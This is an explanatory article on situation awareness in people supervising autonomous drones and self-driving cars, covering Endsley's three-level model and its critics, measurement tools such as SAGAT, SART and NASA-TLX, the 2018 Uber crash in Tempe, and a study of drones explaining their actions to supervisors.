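# Situation awareness in people who supervise autonomous systems, and how explanations affect it

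## What must a person supervising an autonomous system be aware of?

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means for their task, and what will probably happen next. Military pilots used the term before psychologists did. Researchers took it up in the late 1980s to study cockpits, and have since applied it to hospitals, power-grid control rooms, ships and cars. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found 2,860 empirical studies published between 1975 and 2024 across eleven fields, including system autonomy, the study of machines that decide and act largely by themselves.

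Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, search drones and crewless ships usually still have a supervisor, a person who watches the system and can step in. The supervisor may sit behind a steering wheel that turns by itself or at a desk a thousand kilometres away, and may be called an operator, remote pilot, safety driver or fallback driver. Supervisors may have almost nothing to do for hours and then have to do something difficult within seconds. Whether they manage it depends heavily on what they knew just before they had to act.

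### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe control as a loop of sensing the situation, deciding, acting, and sensing the result. Someone who flies a drone with a pair of sticks is in the loop, because the drone needs their input to fly. A person is on the loop if the drone plans and flies its own route while they monitor it and can override it. They are out of the loop if they no longer follow what the drone or its surroundings are doing, and would therefore be slow or unable to step in.

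An employer or a designer can assign a person to a role in the loop or on it, but people end up out of the loop by drifting there, often without noticing. Kaber and Endsley (1997) use the term more broadly in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, counting monitoring and supervisory control themselves as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. That definition is too pessimistic, since a supervisor can be on the loop and follow events closely, but it is a fair warning that supervisors tend to drift out of the loop.

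### Three levels of awareness, two things to be aware of

The standard account of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with machines. Her 1988 definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. She published the full theory in 1995.

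In an invented example, four drones are searching a moor at dusk for a missing walker. They choose their own routes and heights, and one supervisor watches all four on a screen. Perception is noticing that drone 3 has reported mist, slowed down and lost height. Comprehension is understanding that a person lying in the heather would be hard to see through the mist, so the last strip of ground may need a second search. Projection is foreseeing that the wind will push the mist into drone 4's sector within ten minutes.

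The supervisor here has to know about both the moor and the drones. Each level of situation awareness therefore covers both the environment and the machine, including the machine's plans as well as its current state.

| Level | The environment | The machine |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Mist covers the western valley | Drone 3 has slowed and descended from 60 to 35 metres |
| Comprehension | A person on the ground there would be hard to see from the usual height | The drone descended to keep the ground in view of its camera; it has no fault |
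| Projection | The mist will reach drone 4's sector in about ten minutes | Drone 4 will descend too, and a power line crosses its sector |

A supervisor who knew only what is in the middle column would understand the weather but have no warning that drone 4 was descending towards the power line. Aviation learned this through accidents. In slides from 2000 for the firm SA Technologies, Endsley describes being out of the loop as trouble keeping track of both "the state of the automation and the state of the system". One of her cases is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have confused two autopilot modes, so that an intended descent angle of 3.3 degrees became a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. If so, they were unaware of how the autopilot would interpret the number they entered.

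In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) attributes the difficulty of knowing all this at once to limits on attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Experience eases both limits. A practised supervisor has a mental model, a stored understanding of how mist and drones normally behave, and can fill in most of the table from the word "mist" alone. Mental models are less dependable with autonomous systems because they have to cover software whose workings the supervisor has never seen.

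Perception does not always come first in Endsley's model, although the numbering of the levels has led many readers to think it does. A supervisor who expects mist (projection) looks for it (perception), and may understand a faint grey patch on the camera image that another person would overlook.

Awareness is also different from acting well. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, insists on separating it from decision, choice and action. A supervisor can understand the mist perfectly and still send the drone the wrong way. Performance can also be good while awareness is minimal, as the psychologists Adams, Tenney and Pew observed of automated flight in 1995. This makes lost awareness hard to spot on the loop, because as long as the drones fly well, the search goes equally well whether the supervisor is alert or lost track twenty minutes ago.

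### Disputes over the concept

Endsley's definition treats awareness as something a person has at a given moment, which can be more or less complete. Many researchers think this view is wrong. In *State-of-Science*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017) review the alternatives and find that this view assumes that awareness sits in the heads of individuals, that a true state of affairs exists for them to know, and that an expert's or a rulebook's standard shows how good their awareness is. They accept that all three assumptions hold well enough for a pilot going through a checklist, but the assumptions hold less well in a fluid situation with several good ways to proceed. They add that experts' mental representations tend to be sparser than those of novices. A skilled supervisor may hold less detail in mind and perform better as a result, which is a problem for any test that counts remembered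 details.

Smith and Hancock proposed in 1995 that awareness is a process. They built on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, in which what people know directs where they look and what they do, and what they then find changes what they know. The drone supervisor who suspects mist turns drone 2's camera towards the head of the valley. This teaches her something, but it also changes the situation, because the camera no longer covers the same ground. On this view, awareness arises from the interaction between her mind and the environment, rather than being located in either one. *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), a commentary on Endsley's work, similarly argues that the mind is better understood as a means of adapting to what a situation demands than as a set of inner structures.

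Other researchers study awareness across more than one person. Those who study teams ask how much of the situation each member needs to understand and how much all of them must understand in common. Artman and Garbis in 1998, and Stanton with various colleagues from 2006, went further and attributed awareness to the whole system of people and equipment. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with Air France flight 447, an airliner lost over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the three tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not know why it had disconnected, what control inputs would steady the aircraft, or that the aircraft had stalled and was falling fast. An investigator who examined only what the pilots understood would miss part of the failure, because the equipment had stopped measuring airspeed correctly before the pilots lost track of what was happening.

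A harsher criticism is that the concept explains nothing. In 2004, the accident researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that "loss of situation awareness" is a folk model, an everyday label that passes for a cause. It is circular to explain an operator's error by his loss of awareness and then infer that loss from the error. Dekker later also objected that accident reports can use the phrase to blame one person for a badly designed system. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) responds from the distributed view of situation awareness. It grants that Dekker would be entirely right if awareness were a component that breaks inside a person, but argues that systems lose awareness, not individuals.

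Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, concluded that the criticisms of her model rest on misreadings. She argued that its levels do not form a fixed sequence and that it covers more than what happens in a person's head, since goals, displays and the surroundings all feed into it. She also rejected the idea that equipment can be aware. Wickens agreed that critics had misread the model and strongly endorsed the concept of situation awareness for practical work. Some critics remained unsatisfied, pointing out that her own diagram represents the environment with little more than an arrow.

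The charge of circularity is the most serious of these. It is damaging to an accident report that infers a state of mind from a bad outcome. It has much less force against an experiment in which researchers establish what people know before anything goes wrong and then see who copes, because the results could contradict the claim that poor awareness leads to poor intervention. On the dispute between the individual and the distributed view, Stanton and colleagues themselves recommend choosing the model to fit the problem. Endsley's three levels fit well when the problem is what one supervisor takes from one screen, but they are too narrow to explain why that supervisor sat alone in front of it.

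### Why automation wears awareness away

A person doing a task continually learns about it. A driver steering through a bend feels how slippery the road is, and a pilot searching for a walker by hand knows which gullies the camera has covered. When an automated system takes over the task, the person no longer learns these things by doing the work.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the idea with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, took over part of the decision-making and then failed, leaving people to decide for themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including reduced vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback.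 They thought the most likely was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who only follow a decision do not absorb the information as well as people who have to make it. The experiment shows that low awareness and slow recovery occur together under automation, but it is weaker evidence that one causes the other, since passivity might produce both.

Some kinds of automation reduce situation awareness more than others. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a study of thirty people working on a simulated control task. The experimenters varied whether the computer monitored, generated options, chose among them or carried out the choice, and they made the automation fail several times. When the computer carried out the choices, performance improved during normal operation, but people recovered less well after a failure.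 When the computer did the choosing, awareness was higher and workload lower, though performance improved only slightly. Awareness therefore depends largely on which work is left to people and whether that work keeps them in touch with events, rather than simply falling as automation increases.

A person supervising a capable autonomous system may have no part of the task left except monitoring, which people do badly. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, lapses when little happens for a long time, and even less happens when the system is reliable.

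The supervisor must also be aware of the machine's reasoning, which they cannot see directly. When drone 3 loses height, the altitude reading shows the descent but not its cause. The cause might be mist, a failing motor, or a shape in the heather that could be the missing walker, and each calls for a different response. Designers use the term transparency for how much of the system's perception, reasoning and predictions the display shows. One way to increase transparency is an explanation, which is a message from the system about why it acts as it does. For example, "Mist ahead, descending to 35 metres" would supply much of the information listed in the machine column of the table.

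Finally, a supervisor may have to divide their attention among several machines, as remote staff for driverless taxis often do. This can affect workload, the mental effort that a task demands, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate it. *The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload* (2023) reports two simulator experiments that used an assistant for assigning unmanned vehicles and a semi-autonomous system for holding a ship in position. In one experiment, each participant worked with different numbers and types of these agents. With more agents, participants had a higher workload and lower situation awareness, and were further out of the loop. More complex agents also raised workload, and a mixture of types left people with lower awareness than a single type did, presumably because people need a separate mental model for each type. In the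 other experiment, which varied the agents' transparency, greater transparency went with better awareness, better performance and a lower workload. The lower workload was less predictable, since a fuller display gives people more to read.

The study recommends that designers who can change only one thing look first at the number of agents, and turn to transparency where several agents are unavoidable. On the moor, a search team with a spare supervisor would therefore split the four drones between two people before trying to improve the messages. This advice is sensible, but it takes more staff, and much of the appeal of autonomous systems is that they need fewer people.

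### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that the Advanced Technologies Group of Uber, the ride-hailing company, had fitted with its own driving system. The supervisor in the driver's seat had covered this route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the United States agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the supervisor. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes in unusual detail what the system detected and where the supervisor was looking.

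| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
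| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Raises her eyes at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the supervisor takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The supervisor braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The provider's records show that the supervisor's mobile phone, which was in the console, streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In Endsley's terms, she failed at the first level because she did not perceive the pedestrian, and so she could not understand the situation or project what would happen next. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin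 to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the supervisor's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because of her phone, as the probable cause.

Yet even an attentive supervisor would have known little about the system. Each time it changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Once it predicted a collision, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the supervisor could take over, but it sounded no alert telling the supervisor to act. If the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The tablet on the dashboard displayed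 the route and the car's movement. A supervisor who saw the pedestrian in time might reasonably have waited a moment for the car to brake.

The NTSB put much of the blame on the company, so the distributed view of awareness is useful here. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber placed two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single person. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. Uber also filmed its supervisors but seldom looked at the recordings. When it did, between April 2017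 and February 2018, it caught 18 supervisors breaking the rule against phones.

That number makes it hard to treat the Tempe supervisor as an exception. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means inadequate monitoring of an automated system, usually because the system rarely fails. Automation bias is a related tendency to accept what a machine reports or advises despite available evidence against it, and experiments have examined how explanations affect this bias. The Tempe supervisor had stopped checking the system, and it had given her no false report to believe. The NTSB says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that the better the automation, the more complacent they are likely to become.

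A spoken explanation might have saved the woman's life if it had come early enough. Text on the tablet was unlikely to reach a supervisor who was watching television. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. That is a much better reason to delay braking than to delay a warning. But a warning at 1.2 seconds would have helped very little, since the supervisor looked up at about that moment anyway and it was already too late. "Unknown object, left lane", spoken earlier, while the system kept changing its classification of what was in the next lane, would have left her more than two seconds. However, the same message would presumably also have sounded for every other object that confused the sensors, on a route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

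## How is situation awareness measured?

The camera in the Tempe car recorded where the supervisor was looking, but not what she knew. Researchers try to find out what supervisors know by stopping the task to ask them questions, asking questions while the task continues, having supervisors rate themselves, having experts rate them, or recording signals from their eyes and bodies. They report the results of all these methods as "situation awareness", although the results often disagree.

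Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, brought together 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies and found 38 measurement tools. The tool with the most evidence of validity, meaning that it measures awareness and not something else, involves freezing the task to ask people questions. Reviewers also criticised this tool the most for being awkward to use. Researchers had tried 26 of the tools on healthcare professionals and only six on drivers, so much of the evidence comes from people doing a job themselves rather than supervising a machine.

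### Freezing the task

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. A person works in a simulator until the experimenter freezes it at an unpredictable moment and blanks the displays. The person then answers questions about the situation at that moment. The experimenter scores the answers by comparing them with the simulator's records or with the answers of experts who had full information.

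Suppose that the search on the moor is a simulation, and that the experimenter freezes it just after drone 3 has descended in the mist. The supervisor might answer like this:

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Her answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which drones have changed height in the last two minutes? | Drone 3 | Drone 3 | 1 |
| Comprehension | What condition is drone 3 in? | No fault; it descended to keep the ground in view | It has a failing motor | 0 |
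| Projection | Will another drone descend in the next ten minutes? If so, which? | Yes, drone 4 | No | 0 |

The operator saw the descent but misunderstood it, so her forecast was wrong too. Suppose that over three freezes she answers all three perception questions correctly, but only one of three on comprehension and one of three on projection. Her scores are 100, 33 and 33 per cent. Pooling them would give her five marks out of nine, the same as a colleague who noticed less but understood more. They need different help from a display, so the published guidance is to score each level separately.

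According to the guidance Moens and colleagues describe, experimenters should give people three to five practice runs, wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, and leave three to six minutes between freezes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Many researchers do less, freezing only once or asking questions only at the end.

Answers can be marked objectively, but writing good questions takes work and judgement. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends starting with a goal-directed task analysis, in which experts on a job help to list its goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. A question about the colour of a drone's icon would be easy to mark but useless, because no decision depends on the colour.

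SAGAT scores do not seem simply to reflect how good people's memories are, even though people answer with the screen blank. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. SAGAT may still underrate skilled supervisors, who tend to hold less detail in mind.

Another objection, raised by the psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods in 1995, is that stopping people and prompting them may change the awareness the experimenter wants to measure. A supervisor who has just answered a question about height may watch the altitude readings for the rest of the session. In Endsley's review, none of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload from the freezes found any. This partly answers the objection, but the questions may still teach people what to watch. Experimenters also cannot freeze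 a real drone in flight, so SAGAT is used almost entirely in simulators.

### Asking while the task continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in 1995, the task keeps running and the displays stay visible during questioning. A signal indicates that a question is waiting. The supervisor accepts it when she has time, and the experimenter measures how long she then takes to answer correctly. For example, if the question is which drone will meet the mist next, a supervisor who has been following the weather can answer at once, one who knows where to find the forecast needs a little longer, and one who has lost track has to search the screen.

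SPAM therefore counts knowing where to look as awareness, which SAGAT does not. But a slow answer may only mean that the supervisor was busy, and SPAM scores correlate with workload. Because she can delay a question until she is less busy, the method may also measure her awareness when it is at its best. The questions are also an extra task, and six of the 15 SPAM studies that Endsley reviewed found that the questions harmed performance or raised workload.

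Endsley's meta-analysis compared the sensitivity of SAGAT and SPAM, meaning the share of studies in which each measure detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64 per cent of studies.

These percentages probably overstate how sensitive both methods are, because journals are more likely to publish studies in which the expected difference appears. A measure would also count as insensitive if it correctly found that a new display made no difference to awareness. Endsley invented SAGAT, one of the two techniques she compared. Moens and colleagues note that all the evidence they found for SAGAT's validity came from two of her reviews, though those reviews summarise more than 200 studies by many different researchers. SAGAT's lead over SPAM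 is more credible than the 94 per cent figure. Researchers also dispute whether high scores on either method go with better performance.

SAGAT and SPAM may also be less consistent than their reputation suggests. Green and colleagues describe both as reliable, meaning that they give similar results when repeated, but Moens and colleagues found little evidence of this. For SAGAT, they found some favourable but low-quality evidence, and a study of nursing students in which its internal consistency ranged from poor to acceptable. They found no evidence that SPAM is reliable.

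### Rating one's own awareness

It is much cheaper to ask people how aware they were. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor developed for the design of aircrew systems, consists of ten ratings that a person gives after the task, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Three concern the demand of the situation, four the supply of attention that the person could bring to it, and three the person's understanding. The total is:

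awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The formula is based on the idea that people understand less of a situation when it demands more attention than they can supply. The problem is that very different people can get the same total. Suppose two supervisors, Ruth and Tom, have each just finished a search with four drones.

| Ratings | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Demand: instability, complexity, variability | 5 + 6 + 4 = 15 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
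| Supply: arousal, concentration, division of attention, spare capacity | 6 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 17 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 6 = 18 |
| Understanding: quantity of information, quality of information, familiarity | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 |
| Awareness | 18 − (15 − 17) = 20 | 8 − (6 − 18) = 20 |

Ruth understood a difficult search well but had almost no capacity left, while Tom understood little of a search that he found easy. A designer should probably give Ruth fewer drones and Tom better information, but couldn't work this out from their totals.

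Tom may even have found the search easy because he never noticed the mist. Someone who misses a change without realizing it can't account for it in any self-rating. They will rate the situation as stable and simple, and under the formula a low demand rating raises the score.

Most studies that compare SART with SAGAT or SPAM find no significant correlation. Endsley and colleagues compared SART with SAGAT in 1998 and found that SART correlated more closely with people's confidence and with how well they thought they had performed. Hindsight also affects SART scores, because a person whose search happened to succeed may conclude that they knew what was going on. The clearest evidence that SART scores can reflect confidence more than knowledge comes from a study using QUASA, in which people answer factual questions and state how sure they are of each answer. People with higher SART scores were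 more confident in their answers but got fewer of them right.

Self-ratings are still useful because they measure a supervisor's confidence, and a supervisor who wrongly believes they understand the situation sees no reason to check. But confidence is different from awareness, so researchers need to measure both to find out whether they match.

### Workload inside the awareness score

Most experiments on explanations measure workload alongside awareness, because explanations may tire people as well as inform them. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and their own performance, with higher numbers meaning worse performance. In the full version, they also choose which item in each of the 15 pairs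 contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item becomes its weight in the overall score.

Ruth's sheet might look like this:

| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

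The products add up to 855, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 57. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 43 for the same sheet. Workload scores from different studies may therefore not be comparable if the teams calculated them differently. The six items may not suit every task either. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, suspected that some items matter less when pilots train in a simulator, and examined whether a shorter version would be enough. Physical demand may likewise matter little for a supervisor at a desk.

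Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) are more critical of the NASA-TLX in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*. They reviewed its use in human–computer interaction research and found widespread faults in how researchers administered, analysed and reported it. They then ran an experiment with the NASA-TLX and a newer workload questionnaire, and found little evidence that the two agreed or that either responded to the differences that matter to researchers in the field. Part of the difficulty is that researchers haven't agreed on what mental workload is, and one review cited in the paper counted 68 definitions. The NASA-TLX still records reasonably well how hard people felt a task was, which is often all that a study of explanations needs, but a small difference in scores between two displays deserves little weight.

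SART has a further problem because two of its three parts, demand and supply, closely resemble workload. Braarud (2021), in *Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)*, used factor analysis to find which ratings from licensed control room operators rose and fell together. The SART ratings for demand and supply grouped with mental demand, time pressure and effort from the NASA-TLX, while the ratings for understanding formed a separate group. A change in the SART total may therefore reflect how hard people found the task rather than how much they knew.

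*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 18 people watched a simulated self-driving vehicle and a simulated drone as other vehicles or drones closed in. The participants filled in SART and the NASA-TLX after every trial. In all six conditions, people who gave higher ratings for demand on SART also reported a higher workload on the NASA-TLX, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

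When the participants had only screens to go by, their average SART total was 21.3 for the ground vehicle and 16.0 for the drone. Most of this apparent loss of awareness came from a rise in how demanding people found the task, which the workload questionnaire had already detected. On average, demand rose by 5.6 points, partly offset by a 2.4-point rise in supply, while understanding fell by only about 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues advise analysing the three parts of the score separately, which readers cannot do if a study publishes only the total.

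### Watching the person

In observer ratings, a trained expert watches someone work and scores their behaviour on a fixed list of items, such as whether a platoon leader asks for the reports he needs. The observer may know things about the situation that the person does not, and can score events as they happen without relying on anyone's memory.

An observer rating someone's situation awareness sees only behaviour and has to guess at the knowledge behind it. Moens and colleagues report that when experts rate several skills at once, such as communication and teamwork, they often agree least about situation awareness. Observer rating suits surgical teams, who talk and move about, but it seems a poor fit for a supervisor on the loop, who may sit still and say nothing for an hour whether or not she is following every drone.

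Instruments can detect more than an observer can. Eye trackers record where people look, how often and for how long. Researchers also measure heart rate and use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. These measurements are continuous and don't interrupt the supervisor, so in principle they could show when a supervisor begins to lose track of what the system is doing, which a questionnaire given afterwards cannot.

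*Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reviews how well physiological signals match the direct measures. Moens and colleagues counted ten studies in that review that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, four of which found a significant correlation. Measures that people control, such as how often and how long they look at something, did best. Blinking and pupil size did worse, and pupils also react to light, emotion and workload. The EEG results are promising but come from only three studies, all of which found a correlation with answers to questions about the situation.

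People can also look at something without taking it in. Eye movements are mainly evidence about perception, and they are better at showing that a person was unaware of something than that they were aware of it. The Tempe supervisor was looking down, which shows that she was not following the road. If she had been looking straight at the pedestrian, the camera footage alone would not have shown whether she understood that the car was not going to brake.

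Some researchers infer situation awareness from performance alone. This is circular, and it is also unreliable because, as Green and colleagues warn, good awareness makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee it.

### Measuring awareness when the machine explains itself

An explanation can interfere with each of these measures. A SAGAT question may ask for something the explanation has just stated. If drone 3 reports "Mist ahead, descending to 35 metres" and the experimenter then asks for the drone's height, anyone who read the message can answer, while people who saw no message have to work the height out from the display. This almost guarantees that the group with explanations will score higher, even if its members understand the search no better.

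In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022), participants may have been able to answer some of the questions from the explanations alone. They watched videos of an automated car and, after the first part of each one, answered a perception, a comprehension and a projection question. In the practice video, the perception question was which road user was in front of the car, and the answer was a pedestrian. In one of the test videos, some participants saw the explanation "Running pedestrian detected", and others also saw that the pedestrian intended to cross the street. If the test questions resembled the practice ones, participants could have earned the perception and comprehension marks from the explanations without looking at the street. The videos also lasted only 30 to 45 seconds, although three minutes should pass before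 the first pause for questions, and the researchers added all the answers into a single score out of 18. The higher scores of the participants who received explanations are therefore hard to interpret.

A supervisor who learns of the mist from a drone's message does know about the mist, and explanations are meant to pass on such facts, but this knowledge does not show that she understands the situation. A better test would include questions whose answers follow from the message but do not appear in it, such as which strip of ground needs a second search or which drone will descend next. It would also include questions about the three drones that sent no message, since an explanation from one drone may draw attention away from the others.

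SPAM has a similar problem. Because the display stays visible, a quick answer may show only that the explanation was easy to find and read. That is a good quality in a display, but it tells us more about the design than about the supervisor's situation awareness.

Explanations can distort self-ratings more easily than other measures, because a fluent explanation can make people feel that they understand. Suppose drone 3 reports that it is descending because of mist, but the real cause is a failing motor. A supervisor who believes the message will feel well informed and find the situation undemanding, so her SART score will be high even though she is wrong about the most important fact. A SAGAT question about the drone's condition would reveal her error, as long as the experimenter marks her answer against the motor's true state rather than the drone's report.

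## What happened when drones explained their own actions to a supervisor?

Drone 3's message about the mist resembles one from a real system. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested explanations from search drones that fly lower and slower when their cameras detect mist. The display stated each event together with the drone's action, used graphical cues to direct attention, and put related information in one place. People seemed to follow two drones better when the display gave them less to read, but the study was too small to establish this and did not test the three features separately.

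### Four ways a display can mislead

The drones belong to DroneResponse, a search-and-rescue system that researchers at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana designed with firefighters from South Bend. *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team planned the system's screen. They worked from Endsley's list of eight common display faults, which she calls the demons of situation awareness. Four of these faults shaped the 2021 study.

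Information overload occurs when a screen shows more than a person can process. For example, nobody can use a constantly changing readout of a drone's latitude and longitude in real time. An operator has a wrong mental model when they misunderstand how the system behaves, for example by assuming that a drone trained on images taken in clear daylight recognises people as well in fog as in sunshine.

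Misplaced salience means that colours, alarms or warnings draw attention in a way that leads people to connect the wrong things. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that in 1988 shot down an airliner with 290 people on board. An operator had confused the airliner's data with a military aircraft's, partly because of the display. Attentional tunnelling means focusing on one source of information for so long that others go unnoticed. A display encourages this if it lets a supervisor enlarge one drone's video until it covers the other drones' status messages.

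The team also added a fault of its own to the list, "enigmatic autonomy", in which a drone changes what it is doing and the operator cannot tell why. Explanations are the obvious remedy, but each one adds text to the screen, usually in an eye-catching place, about one drone among several. Explanations can therefore also cause overload and tunnelling, and the 2021 study was an attempt to find a tolerable balance.

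### The first version and the redesign

The DroneResponse screen has a map with a coloured icon for each drone, and a side panel with each drone's status and live video. In the first version of the explanations, a label beside the icon named the event, such as mist. A separate box in the drone's colour gave the drone's response, the reason for it, and the changes to its height and speed. The box also had controls for acknowledging or suspending the drone's action. The box appeared automatically, because a supervisor in a fast-moving search may not know there is anything to ask about.

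Twenty-six students on a course about drone software watched recordings of simulated missions and wrote down what they thought was happening. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang report that 83 per cent of the students could not understand or validate all the simultaneous events. That figure may come from a smaller group, since 21 of the 26 students would be 81 per cent and 22 would be 85. Either way, the first version was clearly failing, even for viewers who already knew how such drones operate.

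The researchers then made four changes:

- They put the event and the drone's response together in a short message beside its icon, so that people would be less likely to confuse one drone's actions with another's.
- They added camera frames to the explanation box, so that a supervisor could check a reported sighting without looking across to the video panel.
- They showed the box only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a set threshold. Above the threshold, a coloured border around the drone's entry in the side panel indicated that it was acting on its own decision.
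- When a drone needed someone to take over, its status changed to a request for human control, with a blinking picture of a handheld controller.

The third change created the study's two kinds of explanation. A minimal explanation contained only the event-action pair, and a detailed one also included the box.

### The test

The researchers recorded five missions of about 90 seconds each. They recruited people without drone experience through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each of them one video. They collected responses from 109 workers who had passed a screening test, then discarded two from people who had not watched the whole video, 31 that were vague or irrelevant, and one that was incomplete. That should leave 75, but they report analysing 78.

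The researchers recruited seven experts through their own contacts, and each expert watched all five videos in random order. The experts had one to five years of experience with drones. They included pilots and professional developers, but three were researchers working on computer vision for drones, so not all the experts supervised searches for a living.

Participants imagined that they were emergency responders monitoring the search. The video froze after a drone had explained its actions, and participants described in writing what was happening and answered multiple-choice questions. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang say they used SAGAT, but their method departs from the published guidance. They timed the freeze to follow an explanation, the videos were too short, and the main awareness figures came from the researchers' interpretation of participants' written descriptions. Participants also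 rated their workload on the unweighted NASA-TLX, without the item on physical demand.

| Video | What the drones reported | Explanation | Workers who understood all the reported events and actions | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person (false); drone starts tracking | Minimal | 87.5% | 66.0 |
| 2 | Mist (true); drone flies lower and slower | Minimal | All | 72.5 |
| 3 | Mist (false) and a person (true) | Minimal | 64% | 86.0 |
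| 4 | Mist (false) and a person (true) | Detailed | 48% | 84.5 |
| 5 | A mechanical failure and a change of route (both true) | Not listed as minimal; blinking request for help | 70% | 74.0 |

The main comparison is between videos 3 and 4, which had the same two kinds of event and the same drone responses. With minimal explanations, 64 per cent of workers understood both events and how the drones responded, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations. In the multiple-choice answers, workers also got more of the mission's status right in the minimal video (39.5 per cent) than in the detailed one (32 per cent).

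The experts' answers were also better with the minimal version. Six of the seven knew about both drones' actions in video 3. In video 4, five found the person in the camera footage but were unsure about the details of the other event. Differences in skill between the two groups cannot explain this result, because the same experts saw both videos. But seven is very few, and the researchers do not report the experts' results on the same measure for both videos.

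The shorter version did not lower workload scores. The median (middle) score was 86.0 for the minimal video and 84.5 for the detailed one, a difference too small to mean anything. If leaving out the box had spared people much effort, the minimal score should have been lower. Watching two drones do different things in 90 seconds may be so demanding that the amount of text hardly matters.

### How people divided their attention

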